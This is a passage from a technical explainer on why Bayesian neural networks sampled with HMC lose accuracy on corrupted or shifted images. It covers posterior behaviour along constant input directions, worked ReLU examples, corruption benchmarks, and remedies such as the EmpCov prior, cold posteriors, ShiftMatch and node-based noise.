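Let $w$ be the weight on a pixel that is black in every training image, and let $W'$ be all the other weights. The network multiplies $w$ by zero on every training image, so $w$ has no effect on the likelihood. If $w$ is also independent of the other weights under the prior, Bayes' rule gives the posterior in two lines:

$$p(\mathcal{D}\mid w,W')=p(\mathcal{D}\mid W')$$

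$$p(w,W'\mid\mathcal{D})\;\propto\;p(\mathcal{D}\mid W')\,p(W')\,p(w)\;\propto\;p(W'\mid\mathcal{D})\,p(w)$$

By Lemma 1 of the study, the posterior for $w$ is still the prior after 60,000 training images, so every sample from the posterior contains a new random value for $w$. The MAP solution instead sets $w$ to the value with the highest prior density, which is zero for the usual Gaussian prior.

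The difference is visible in trained networks. Izmailov and colleagues arranged the 784 weights leading into one hidden neuron as an image. The MAP weights formed a clear structure with values near zero around the border, while the weights in an HMC sample looked like random noise.

Ordinary training brings $w$ to zero only through weight decay. The fit doesn't depend on $w$, so without weight decay $w$ would keep its random starting value. Networks trained without weight decay were still fairly robust, because standard starting values are small. When Izmailov and colleagues made the starting values larger, a fully connected network became less accurate on most corruptions. This supports the explanation without relying on Bayesian inference, since large leftover weights did harm even in a single network.

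### One neuron and 100 unused pixels

Suppose a corruption raises 100 unused pixels from 0 to 1, and each pixel's weight into a neuron has a Gaussian prior with variance 1/100, the value that Izmailov and colleagues used for their MNIST networks. The unused pixels then add the sum of 100 independent random weights to the neuron's total. This sum has mean 0 and variance 100 × 1/100 = 1.

Call the contribution of the familiar pixels and the bias $a$, and hold it fixed. Across samples from the posterior, the neuron's total is $a+sZ$, where $Z$ is a standard Gaussian variable and $s=1$ here. Its average output after the ReLU is

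$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,a+sZ)]=\int_{-a/s}^{\infty}(a+sz)\,\varphi(z)\,dz=a\,\Phi(a/s)+s\,\varphi(a/s)$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard Gaussian density and $\Phi$ is the probability that $Z$ falls below a given value. For $a=-1$, this is −0.159 + 0.242 = 0.083. The MAP solution ignores the unused pixels, so its output stays at 0.

| Familiar contribution $a$ | MAP output | Average output over samples | Standard deviation over samples |
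|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.399 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.083 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.008 | 0.98 |

The noise averages to zero, but its effect on the output doesn't, because the ReLU cuts off negative totals and keeps positive ones. Drawing more samples therefore doesn't remove the shift. The last column shows a larger problem. A neuron that should output 1 has a standard deviation of 0.87 across samples, and it switches off in 16% of them. A neuron with $a=-1$, which should be off, switches on in 16% of samples. Noise disturbs every neuron in the layer this way, so the next layer gets a pattern of outputs unlike the ones it learned from.

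The disturbance depends on how many pixels light up and how brightly. If only MNIST's 65 unused pixels light up, each at a brightness of 1, $s$ falls to 0.81 and the shift at $a=-1$ is 0.042, half as large.

Proposition 1 of the study extends the argument to the whole network, showing that the average prediction depends on the value of the unused pixel while the MAP prediction does not. In the proof, the pixel becomes extremely bright. A ReLU network's outputs then grow in proportion to the pixel's value, and the rest of the image contributes a negligible amount. As a result, each sampled network predicts a label unrelated to the digit.

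This limit is more extreme than anything a camera would produce, and the formal proof assumes that the other weights are bounded, which isn't strictly true under a Gaussian prior. The proposition proves that the average is sensitive to the unused pixel, but experiments are needed to measure how much a realistic amount of noise would reduce accuracy.

### Why linear models escape

If the neuron had no ReLU, the noise would cancel. Consider a Bayesian linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs. The 100 lit pixels would still add a random term to each sample's prediction, but these terms have mean zero, so the average prediction would remain $a$. In symbols,

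$$\mathbb{E}[x^\top w]=x^\top\,\mathbb{E}[w]=x^\top w_{\text{MAP}}$$

The second step holds because the posterior in this model is Gaussian, and a Gaussian's mean is also its peak. Izmailov and colleagues note that the same is true of Gaussian process regression. The model must be linear in its weights, but it can use any fixed non-linear functions of the inputs.

If a test input moves away from the training data by a vector $v$ in a direction that the data doesn't cover, the variance of the prediction grows by $v^\top\Sigma_0 v$, where $\Sigma_0$ is the prior covariance of the weights. In the example, it grows by 1. The linear model's best guess stays the same and its error bars widen, which is how researchers hoped BNNs would behave. A neural network doesn't have this guarantee because its weights act through non-linear functions.

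### Any constant combination of inputs

Pixels that are always black would be easy to remove before training. But the problem also arises if every pixel varies, as long as some combination of pixels stays constant. Suppose that two neighbouring pixels have equal brightness in every training image. Their joint contribution to a neuron is

$$x^1w_1+x^2w_2=\frac{(x^1+x^2)(w_1+w_2)}{2}+\frac{(x^1-x^2)(w_1-w_2)}{2}$$

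The second term is always zero in training, so the images provide information only about the sum of the weights. The MAP solution makes the two weights equal. In posterior samples, the difference between them is as random as under the prior. If noise makes one pixel brighter than the other, each sampled network multiplies the difference in brightness by a random number.

Proposition 2 states the general case. Suppose that the first layer's weights and biases have independent Gaussian priors with variance $\alpha^2$, and that every training input satisfies the same linear equation,

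$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}c_i x^i=c_0,\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{m}c_i^2=1$$

Then for each neuron $j$ in the first layer, the matching combination of weights, $\sum_i c_iw_{ij}-c_0b_j$, has the posterior $\mathcal{N}(0,\alpha^2)$, the same as its prior. The MAP solution sets this combination to zero. How far a test input departs from the equation affects the Bayesian model average (BMA) but not the MAP prediction.

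The proof reduces this to Lemma 1 by rotating the coordinates so that $c$ becomes one of the axes. This works because a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction looks the same after any rotation. In the new coordinates, the input along the $c$ axis is always zero, like a black pixel.

The constant $c_0$ is useful in practice because preprocessing often subtracts the dataset's average brightness from each pixel. A black pixel then enters the network as the same negative number every time instead of as zero, so Lemma 1 no longer applies to it directly, but Proposition 2 does.

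Real images rarely satisfy such equations exactly, apart from the unused pixels, but they often come close. The linear model shows why close is enough. Along a principal direction of the data, the posterior variance of a weight is

$$\frac{1}{1/\alpha^2+S/\sigma^2}$$

where $S$ is the sum of the squared training inputs along that direction and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the targets. Take $\alpha^2=1/100$ and $\sigma^2=1$. With $S=0$, the posterior variance is 0.01, the same as the prior's. With $S=10$, it is 0.0091, hardly any smaller. With $S=10{,}000$, it is about 0.0001. A direction in which the images barely vary leaves the weights nearly as free as a direction in which they don't vary at all.

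Izmailov and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. They used principal component analysis, which sorts the directions in image space by how much the training images vary along them. They then projected the first-layer weights onto each direction. Along directions where the images barely varied, the BNN's weights followed the prior almost exactly, while the MAP weights were close to zero.

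They then added noise to the MNIST test images along 50 directions at a time. The BMA and the MAP solution were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions with the most variation. Along the 50 with the least, the MAP solution was very robust and the BMA was not. This is the most direct test of the explanation, because it separates a general weakness to noise from a weakness specific to directions in which the training data do little to constrain the weights.

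### Filters and deeper layers

Most image networks begin with a convolutional layer, which slides a small filter across the image and applies the same weights at every position. Each weight is therefore applied to pixels from the centre of the image as well as the border, so every weight gets data even if a corner pixel is unused.

A convolutional layer does the same calculation as a fully connected layer applied to each small patch of the image. Proposition 3 uses this to extend the earlier result. If all filter-sized patches from the training images satisfy the same linear equation, the corresponding combination of filter weights keeps its prior distribution. Natural patches probably satisfy no such equation exactly, so in practice the argument again depends on directions in which the patches vary little. In a network with 5 × 5 filters trained on MNIST, the BNN's weights followed the prior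 along these directions, while the MAP weights were near zero.

This helps predict which corruptions will do harm. Moving a digit sideways keeps nearly the same patches but in different places, so it shouldn't disturb a convolutional BNN much. Gaussian noise should do more harm because it changes each pixel independently, adding variation in every direction, including those in which the training images had little or no variation.

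The argument also applies to deeper layers. A hidden neuron whose output is zero on every training image acts like an unused pixel for the layer above it. If the lower layers' weights are held fixed, the weights leading out of that neuron keep their prior distribution, and a corrupted image that activates the neuron will disturb the prediction. The combination that stays constant in training and causes the damage can also be a product, as in Izmailov and colleagues' example of a network unit that multiplies powers of its inputs. Sums matter most in ordinary networks because their layers compute weighted sums.

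### Tests on corrupted digits and photographs

Izmailov and colleagues used smaller networks than those in the April study so that they could run HMC many times. One was fully connected, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the other was a small convolutional network. For each BNN, they ran one HMC chain, discarded the first 10 samples and kept 90. They compared the BNNs with a MAP solution and a deep ensemble of ten networks.

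The fully connected BNN was almost as accurate as the MAP solution on clean MNIST digits. The table shows how it did on several corruptions from MNIST-C, a public set of altered digits, and on added Gaussian noise.

| Method | Clean | Gaussian noise | Motion blur | Scaling | Brightness | Stripe | Edges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 98.5% | 70.6% | 86.7% | 77.6% | 50.6% | 34.1% | 68.0% |
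| HMC | 98.2% | 43.2% | 82.1% | 69.5% | 22.3% | 34.8% | 63.3% |
| Variational inference | 97.9% | 62.5% | 82.2% | 70.5% | 68.9% | 47.7% | 70.0% |

The HMC average is 27 points less accurate than the MAP solution under Gaussian noise and 28 points less accurate under increased brightness. The gap is 5 points for blur and 8 for scaling, and HMC is slightly ahead on stripes. Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 1,200 changed accuracy by about three points at most on the corruptions tested. This rules out too few samples as the cause, but the cause could still be a region of weights that the chain never reached.

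The convolutional BNN did worst on fog and brightness. With a Laplace prior, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, it did no better than random guessing, while the deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. With a Gaussian prior, it reached only 32.7% accuracy under Gaussian noise. It was most competitive on rotated, shifted, sheared and rescaled digits, which fits the prediction about patches.

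Constant directions do not explain the results for fog and brightness, however. These corruptions raise the average pixel value, by 0.89 standard deviations for fog and 1.44 for brightness. Patches from MNIST already range from fully black to mostly white, so average brightness isn't constant in training. Izmailov and colleagues point to a different weakness. Adding a constant $k$ to every pixel adds $k$ times the sum of a filter's weights to that filter's output everywhere in the image:

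$$\text{conv}(w,\,x+k)=\text{conv}(w,x)+k\sum_{a,b}w_{a,b}$$

If the sum is negative enough, the filter's output falls below zero at every position, the ReLU sets it to zero, and the network loses whatever that filter detects. A prior designed to fix the constant directions hardly helped with fog or brightness in this network, which is further evidence that the cause is different.

The best-known result on photographs comes from the larger network in the April study. Pixelation replaces fine detail with square blocks, and at the highest intensity the BMA labelled 44% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 69% for the MAP solution, although the BMA was more accurate on clean images. Similarly, the small convolutional network's BNN was more accurate than the deep ensemble on clean photographs but less accurate than even a single MAP solution on most corruptions at the second-highest intensity,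 and noise was the most harmful.

*Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* (2022) provides related evidence at larger scale. It describes a method that adjusts corrupted images so that their spatial correlations match those of the training images. The method greatly improved the accuracy of existing HMC samples on corrupted CIFAR-10 images without retraining.

### House numbers, other photographs and small training sets

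Under domain shift, the results were more mixed. Izmailov and colleagues tested the MNIST-trained networks on over 26,000 images of house numbers from SVHN, cropped and converted to grey. The convolutional BNNs scored almost 20 points below the MAP solution and the deep ensemble, but the Bayesian and non-Bayesian fully connected networks all did about equally well. On a simple version of the explanation, the fully connected BNNs should have done worse too, because photographs fill the border pixels that handwritten digits leave black. They probably didn't because ignoring the border doesn't help much if the patterns learned from the centre no longer fit either.

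The second test used STL-10, another collection of photographs, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. On those nine classes, a BNN trained on CIFAR-10 was more accurate than the MAP solution, though well behind the deep ensemble. So covariate shift alone doesn't make the BMA worse than ordinary training. According to the explanation, that happens only if the shift moves inputs in directions that were nearly constant in the training data, and photographs from a similar source may differ little in those directions.

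If the explanation is right, the problem should also appear without any shift when the training set is very small. Fifty images can constrain at most 50 independent combinations of a neuron's 784 pixel weights, so at least 734 combinations keep their prior distribution. New digits will vary along many of them. Izmailov and colleagues trained the fully connected network on small subsets of MNIST and tested it on ordinary digits:

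| Training images | MAP | HMC |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 66.4% | 53.4% |
| 100 | 74.3% | 65.4% |
| 1,000 | 90.2% | 90.3% |

The gap shrinks from 13 points to zero. The researchers suggest that 1,000 images are enough to show the directions in which the data barely vary, so ordinary test digits no longer vary in unexpected ways, though noisy ones still would. The result also conflicts with the common view that Bayesian averaging is most useful when data are scarce.

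### Why approximate methods lose less

Several approximate methods are robust to shift, most of them because they don't give the unused weights their full posterior spread. In 2019, their results seemed to show that Bayesian averaging protects against shift.

Each member of a deep ensemble, like any MAP solution, has weights near zero in the unused directions, so the ensemble's average ignores those directions too. SWAG (stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian) fits a Gaussian to the weights a network passes through late in ordinary training. By then, weight decay has shrunk the weights in the unused directions, so the Gaussian has little spread along them. Dropout starts from a network close to a MAP solution. Izmailov and colleagues argue that if the full network doesn't respond to a lit corner pixel, it won't respond with some of its units missing either.

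The robustness of variational inference depends on how crude the approximation is. If the fitted Gaussian can have any covariance, it reproduces the posterior's full spread in the unused directions and has the same problem as HMC. The usual version, mean-field, fits a separate Gaussian to each weight, so it can't represent correlations between them.

The two equal pixels show why this helps. The training data closely determine the sum of the two weights but do not constrain their difference. If the weights are independent and each has variance $v$, their sum and their difference both have variance $2v$. To fit the data, the method must make $v$ small, which also shrinks the variance of the difference. The method therefore protects the prediction by accident, because it cannot represent the posterior.

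This protection doesn't extend to pixels that are always black. A separate Gaussian for each weight on those pixels can match the prior exactly, so mean-field variational inference should have the same problem there as HMC. Its score under Gaussian noise in the table, 62.5%, lies between HMC's 43.2% and the MAP solution's 70.6%, as expected if it has only part of HMC's problem. However, it beats both by a wide margin on brightness and stripes, which this argument doesn't explain.

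SGLD, the less computationally demanding sampler from the April study, is harder to reconcile with this explanation. It is designed to sample from the posterior, so its unused weights should also spread out as widely as under the prior. A poster by Izmailov and colleagues lists samplers of this type among the methods that the problem can affect. Yet SGLD was the most accurate method on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. This is more puzzling because Izmailov and colleagues argue in the April study that SGLD's errors should tend to spread its samples more widely than the true posterior.

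Such samplers may move too slowly for the unused weights to spread out fully. Kim and colleagues found that the methods they compared with their own sampler, L2E, mixed poorly and hardly explored the posterior. L2E, which explored more, also lost more accuracy under heavy corruption. But general mixing scores don't show whether the unused weights in particular stayed small, so SGLD's robustness remains unexplained.

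### The same weights can help detection

The mechanism may also explain why a model that predicts badly on unfamiliar images can be good at detecting them. This is an inference from the results above, not a finding of the study.

The weight on an unused pixel has a different value in each network sampled from the posterior. When that pixel lights up, it disturbs each network's output differently, so their predictions diverge, which lets a detector flag the image. But the same disturbances push the networks towards wrong labels. In the extreme case of a very bright pixel, each network's label no longer depends on the digit. If the labels were spread evenly over ten classes, confidence and accuracy would both fall to about 10%.

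The MAP solution gives the same prediction, with the same confidence, for a digit with specks in the corners as for a clean one. It therefore avoids the error, but an operator could not detect from its output that the corners had changed.

HMC's results on detection offer weak support for this. In the April study by Izmailov and colleagues, HMC had a modest lead over a deep ensemble at flagging house numbers and almost none at flagging photographs of other objects. The members of an ensemble all ignore the unused directions, so they can't disagree about them. This would explain the pattern if house numbers depart further from the regularities of the training photographs than other objects do. Measuring how much each dataset varies along the unused directions would test whether they do.

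However, the sampled networks may not disagree. If a corruption pushes most of them towards the same wrong label, their average will be wrong and confident. So although this mechanism explains why detection and error can occur together, some errors may come without a warning.

### Whether an unsure model has done its job

Some would say that a BNN with low accuracy on noisy digits has not failed, because it has no information about lit corner pixels. Its predictions should therefore be uncertain, and the user should refer such images to a person instead of relying on the predicted label.

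A later paper, *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025), supports the first part of this view with almost the same example. It uses a logistic regression, a simple two-class model, with one input that hardly varies in training. The data can't separate this input's effect from that of the model's constant term, so the input's coefficient could be low or high. Slavutsky and Blei argue that the model should become less certain if the input takes a new value at test time. They also propose a prior that depends on the test input, to raise uncertainty further where predictions are likely to get worse.

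But in their example, the extra uncertainty need not reduce accuracy. Suppose the familiar inputs give a score of 1, which a logistic regression converts to a probability of 0.73 for the positive class. Adding a random term with mean 0 and variance 1 to the score lowers the average probability to about 0.70. Symmetric noise of any size leaves it above 0.5, so the model becomes less confident but predicts the same label. In a deep network, the noise first passes through non-linear layers and can also change the label.

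Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that whether a result is surprising is subjective, but they give several reasons to find this one surprising. People can still easily recognise the corrupted images, and a model that represents uncertainty well shouldn't be close to ignorant about a picture that is only slightly unusual. They also cite evidence that models which do better on familiar data usually do better on shifted data too, the opposite of what happened here. Deep ensembles improve on single networks at both detection and accuracy, so good uncertainty doesn't require low accuracy. The abstract of a later invited talk at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, still describes the finding as a surprise.

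These points show that a better model is possible, but not that the BNN's own uncertainty was wrong. Log-likelihood and calibration are better evidence for that. Even a model that can't classify an image at all can be well calibrated if its confidence is low enough. If the BNN's uncertainty were correct, its calibration should stay good even as its accuracy fell.

The measurements on corrupted CIFAR-10 images only partly support the objection. On average, the small convolutional BNN had a better log-likelihood and calibration error than the MAP solution, but under heavy corruption it was much worse than the deep ensemble on both. At the highest intensity of pixelation and of impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, it was worse than even the MAP solution on both. In these two cases, the BNN's stated probabilities were less reliable than an ordinary network's, so its errors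 can't be excused by calling it appropriately unsure.

Even where the doubt follows correctly from the prior, the prior is hard to defend. Under independent Gaussian weights, a corner pixel is as likely to matter as one in the middle of the digit. Readers know that specks in the corner are irrelevant, but a model can't learn this from training images that have no specks there. The MAP solution gets these cases right only because zero is both the peak of the prior and the correct weight for an irrelevant pixel. If a mark in the corner meant that a form was void, the MAP solution would still ignore it and read the digits with full confidence.

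## Attempts at repair: priors, temperature and noise on hidden units

If random weights along constant directions cause the damage, keeping those weights small should prevent much of it. Izmailov and colleagues designed a prior to do this and compared it with more conventional changes to the prior and the posterior. The comparison also tests the explanation, which implies where each remedy should and shouldn't work.

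### A prior built from the training images

The prior's name is EmpCov, short for empirical covariance. It covers only the weights in the first layer, and the other layers keep an ordinary Gaussian prior. First, one subtracts the average value of each pixel, so that the $n$ training images sum to zero. Their covariance matrix is then

$$\Sigma=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_ix_i^\top$$

and the weights leading into each neuron have the prior

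$$p(w^1)=\mathcal{N}(0,\ \alpha\Sigma+\epsilon I)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the overall scale, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number that keeps every variance above zero. Suppose that the images are constant along some direction $p$ of length one, so $x_i^\top p=c$ for every image. Then

$$\Sigma p=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i\,(x_i^\top p)=\frac{c}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i=0$$

$p$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$ with eigenvalue zero, and the variance of the weights along it is only $\epsilon$. Along a principal direction where the images have variance $\sigma_i^2$, the weights have variance $\alpha\sigma_i^2+\epsilon$, so the weights also tend to be small along directions where the images barely vary.

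The training images still provide no information about the weights along $p$, so the posterior there equals the prior, but the prior is now narrow. In the earlier example, lighting 100 unused pixels added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the neuron's total. With $\epsilon=0.0001$, the standard deviation would be 0.1, and a neuron that should output 1 would almost never switch off.

For a convolutional layer, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the filter-sized patches. Izmailov and colleagues tested EmpCov on the fully connected network for MNIST and the small convolutional network for CIFAR-10. EmpCov improved on the Gaussian prior for both networks and made the BNN competitive with a deep ensemble, especially on house numbers and STL-10 photographs. It was also particularly useful against noise, as expected from the explanation. On CIFAR-10, it was the only BNN variant whose log-likelihood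 and calibration consistently matched the ensemble's.

Even with EmpCov, the BNN was less accurate than the MAP solution on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast. Lower contrast shrinks the differences between pixels, so it should add little variation along the constant directions. The lower accuracy therefore probably has another cause.

EmpCov also assumes that directions with little variation don't matter. An older prior, Zellner's g-prior, uses the inverse of the covariance matrix and so gives those directions the largest weights. *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* suggests that the g-prior suits data whose informative features have very different scales, while EmpCov suits images. The assumption can fail even for images. Izmailov and colleagues imagine digits written on various wallpapers, where the wallpaper varies more than the digits and so would get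 larger weights.

They therefore tried priors that rank the directions by variance and shrink the weights at a fixed rate down the ranking. Fast shrinkage helped with Gaussian noise and zigzag lines, and slow shrinkage with shifted digits and fog. So the best prior depends on the corruption, which a user may not know in advance.

### A second prior for brightness and fog

On the convolutional network for MNIST, EmpCov raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, and under impulse noise from 90.7% to 96.5%. But it did little for brightness and fog, and made the results on stripes slightly worse.

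Brightness and fog act through the sum of each filter's weights, so Izmailov and colleagues added a penalty on that sum:

$$p(w)\ \propto\ \mathcal{N}(w\mid 0,\alpha^2I)\times\text{Laplace}\Bigl(\sum_{\text{filter}}w\ \Big|\ 0,\gamma^2\Bigr)$$

The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak at zero, so this SumFilter prior favours filters whose positive and negative weights nearly cancel. If they cancel exactly, brightening the whole image by a constant doesn't change the filter's output, except at the edges.

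With SumFilter, the convolutional BNN did about as well as the MAP solution or better on every MNIST-C corruption except impulse noise and the edges-only images. SumFilter did not help with the added Gaussian noise, and in the fully connected network it helped only with fog and brightness. EmpCov corrected the failures on noise but not those on brightness, while SumFilter did the opposite, which is good evidence that the two kinds of failure have separate causes. The results are weaker evidence that SumFilter would help in practice, because its designers already knew which corruptions EmpCov had failed to fix.

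### A misleading clue that EmpCov cannot remove

EmpCov should not help if the misleading pixels vary during training. Izmailov and colleagues tested this with Shift-MNIST, a version of MNIST in which ten pixels encode the correct label in the training images but not in the test images. A network can learn to use these pixels and ignore the digit.

| Method | Accuracy, convolutional | Accuracy, fully connected | Log-likelihood, convolutional | Log-likelihood, fully connected |
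|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 48.63% | 88.70% | −2.206 | −0.527 |
| BNN, Gaussian prior | 64.27% | 90.83% | −1.326 | −0.598 |
| BNN, EmpCov prior | 64.41% | 86.95% | −1.450 | −1.146 |
| Deep ensemble | 72.99% | 88.73% | −1.041 | −0.527 |

EmpCov changed the convolutional BNN's accuracy by only 0.14 points, lowered the fully connected BNN's by almost four, and worsened the log-likelihood of both. The ten pixels contribute heavily to the directions with the most variation, so EmpCov allows them large weights. The predictions therefore change more when the pixels no longer light up at test time. Unlike unused pixels, these pixels reveal the label, so relying on them improves the fit to the training images. A model cannot infer from the covariance of the images that the pixels will stop lighting up.

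With the convolutional network, the Gaussian BNN beat the MAP solution by almost 16 points, and the deep ensemble gained even more. Averaging can therefore improve accuracy under shift, perhaps because sampled networks differ in how much they rely on the clue.

### Cold posteriors and heavy-tailed priors

A cold posterior raises the posterior density to a power greater than one:

$$p_T(w\mid\mathcal{D})\ \propto\ \bigl(p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)\bigr)^{1/T},\qquad T<1$$

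At a temperature $T$ of 1, this is the ordinary posterior. As $T$ falls toward 0, the samples concentrate around the weight settings with the highest density, and in the limit only the MAP solution remains. The weight on an unused pixel has a Gaussian posterior with variance $\alpha^2$, so cooling reduces its variance to $T\alpha^2$. At $T=0.01$, the noise from 100 lit pixels would again have a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1.

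Cooling should therefore help against noise. In the fully connected MNIST network, temperatures of 0.01 and 0.001 did make the BNN more accurate under Gaussian noise, but not significantly more accurate on other corruptions. On CIFAR-10, they also helped against noise but helped only marginally overall. Cooling narrows the distribution of every weight, including the weights whose variety makes averaging useful, and accuracy on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images fell significantly.

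Cold posteriors also did worse than ordinary ones on MNIST digits with increased brightness. This is harder to explain, because cooling should bring the predictions closer to the MAP solution's, and with the fully connected network, MAP was far more accurate than the BNN on bright digits. The cooled chain may have settled in a different region of weight space from the one ordinary training finds.

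Changing the shape of the prior helped even less. Networks trained with SGD tend to have a few weights much larger than would be likely under a Gaussian, so Izmailov and colleagues tried priors with heavier tails. On MNIST, the Laplace prior beat the MAP solution on stripes, and the Student-t prior matched or beat it on rotated, shifted, sheared and rescaled digits. A third family of priors, which adjusts how quickly the density falls with the overall size of the weights, did well on stripes but lost some accuracy on clean digits. All of these priors did poorly under Gaussian noise, brightness and fog.

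This failure fits the explanation, because a prior that treats every pixel's weight alike doesn't distinguish unused pixels from useful ones, whatever its shape. The prior's spread matters more than its peak, and the Laplace prior in the main MNIST experiments gave each weight a variance of 1/3, compared with 1/100 for the Gaussian. With the Laplace prior, 100 lit pixels would add noise with a variance of about 33 instead of 1.

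### Correcting the hidden layers

EmpCov acts only on the first layer, but hidden neurons that stay off during training can cause the same problem in later layers. *Robustness to corruption in pre-trained Bayesian neural networks* observes that EmpCov is equivalent to keeping a standard prior and multiplying every input by $\Sigma^{1/2}$, which shrinks the inputs along the nearly constant directions. Its method, ShiftMatch, is the correction of spatial correlations mentioned earlier. In every layer, it matches the means and spatial correlations of a batch of test images to those of the training data.

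ShiftMatch could reuse the HMC samples from the April 2021 study because it leaves the training images, and therefore the posterior, unchanged. The table shows how many points of accuracy it added on CIFAR-10-C at the highest intensity, along with the gain from a simpler correction that matches only the mean and variance of each channel (the output of one filter).

| Method | Matching mean and variance | ShiftMatch |
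|---|---|---|
| Single SGD network | 8.2 | 13.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| HMC | 21.9 | 24.6 |

HMC gained about twice as much as the ensemble, and the two ended up with similar accuracy. Correcting only the input images worked much worse than also correcting the hidden layers. Much of the damage therefore appears as changes in the mean and spread of the network's internal signals, and a first-layer prior can correct only part of it.

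ShiftMatch barely changed the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-100 images (0.851 to 0.848) and raised it for house numbers (0.874 to 0.920). A BNN can therefore recover much of its lost accuracy without losing its ability to flag unfamiliar images. But unlike the other remedies, ShiftMatch needs a batch of images with similar corruption, so it can't correct a single odd image on its own. The gains were smaller when half of each batch was clean. The ensemble without ShiftMatch also remained better calibrated than HMC with it.

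### Noise on hidden units

Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling covariate shift with node-based Bayesian neural networks*, put the randomness somewhere else. Their networks keep a single value for each weight, much as in ordinary training, and multiply the signal at each hidden unit by a random number. In the version that worked best, layer $\ell$ computes

$$f^\ell=\sigma\bigl((W^\ell f^{\ell-1}+b^\ell)\circ s^\ell\bigr)$$

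where $\sigma$ is the activation function, $s^\ell$ holds one random multiplier for each unit, and $\circ$ means multiplying unit by unit. The network learns an approximate posterior for the multipliers, of which there are far fewer than weights. This avoids the problem with unused pixels, because their trained weights are close to zero and stay so when multiplied by a random number.

The multipliers also act as implicit corruptions, because during training the network has to label images correctly while they distort its hidden signals, somewhat as a damaged image would. To test this, Trinh and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one starting with twice as much noise as the other. They compared the distortions from the multipliers with the effects of 95 real corruptions on one test image. The noisier network's distortions covered more of the real ones, and it had a better log-likelihood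 on both clean and corrupted test images.

They also searched for image changes that would have the same effect as a given set of multipliers. Each network withstood its own implicit corruptions well, and the noisier network was more robust to the other's corruptions than the other was to its. They describe this as a proof of concept.

Ordinary variational inference tends to reduce the noise as training proceeds. To prevent this, the method adds a reward for entropy with weight $\gamma$. This is equivalent to setting $T=\gamma+1$ in the formula for cold posteriors, which gives a hot posterior, with a temperature above 1. Heating and cooling both help because they act on different things. Cooling shrinks random weights that the network never learned to tolerate, whereas heating increases noise that the network is trained to tolerate. More noise improved performance up to a point and then reduced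 it. Severe corruptions required more noise, which made performance on clean images somewhat worse.

Trinh and colleagues compared these networks with SWAG, a cyclical sampler and ASAM, a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also fit well. On corrupted images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the node-based networks had the lowest error and the best log-likelihood. SWAG did best on CIFAR-10. On clean CIFAR-100 images, the node-based networks were worse calibrated than the others, but their calibration held up under corruption while the others' deteriorated quickly. The node-based networks took about four times as long to train as SWAG.

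A follow-up suggests that much of the benefit may come from the noisy training and not from Bayesian averaging. Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations*, multiply the weights by random numbers during training but make predictions with a single network. They call the method DAMP. It rests on the fact that changing an input $x$ by $\delta$ has the same effect on a neuron as rescaling its weights:

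$$\sum_i w_i(x_i+\delta_i)=\sum_i w_i\Bigl(1+\frac{\delta_i}{x_i}\Bigr)x_i$$

The equation fails when $x_i=0$, so it doesn't cover a black pixel that lights up. DAMP's robustness to such pixels would therefore have to come from weights near zero, as in any MAP solution.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, DAMP cut the average error under corruption from 61.7% with dropout to 58.6%, with about the same error on clean images (23.8% against 23.6%). In smaller experiments, adding random numbers to the weights during training, instead of multiplying the weights by them, was only slightly better than ordinary training. DAMP's benchmarks don't include the node-based networks, so they don't show how much averaging over the multipliers adds.

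### Newer approaches

A function-space prior expresses beliefs about a network's outputs instead of its weights, so it could in principle directly encode the belief that specks in the corner shouldn't change a digit's label. But it is hard to find a distribution over weights that produces the desired outputs. Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, made the activation functions trainable and found that even a BNN with one wide hidden layer could match such priors. This makes function-space priors more practical, but matching a chosen prior well doesn't guarantee accuracy on shifted images.

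*Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) instead lets the distribution over the weights depend on the input, so that uncertainty can grow for unusual inputs. On small regression problems, the method was competitive with ensembles and other Bayesian methods in accuracy and calibration under shift. These problems are much simpler than classifying corrupted photographs.

The method in *Walking on the Fiber* (Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic, 2025) starts at the MAP solution, pushes copies of the network in random directions, and restores the fit with a few steps of ordinary training after each push. A second network then learns to generate similar weight settings quickly. The method's log-likelihood was competitive on MNIST digits rotated by up to 30 degrees and on some CIFAR-10 corruptions.

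Rotation is a mild test, since even the HMC-sampled convolutional networks coped fairly well with it. The comparison ensemble was also weak on CIFAR-10, where its average negative log-likelihood on clean images was 1.55, compared with 0.70 for the new method and 2.30 for assigning equal probability to all ten classes. Reichlin and colleagues sampled only the last two layers of the CIFAR-10 network, so the first-layer weights kept their trained values and could not cause the problem that EmpCov was meant to solve.

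## When exact Bayesian uncertainty fails to mark unfamiliar inputs

Those repairs address only the loss of accuracy. They assume that a BNN's uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) dispute this assumption in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*. They object to the practice of testing new approximations to the posterior on detection benchmarks, as if the true posterior were known to be a good detector. If it isn't, a high detection score doesn't show that an approximation is accurate.

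To keep sampling errors out of the argument, they started with infinitely wide networks, for which exact inference is possible.

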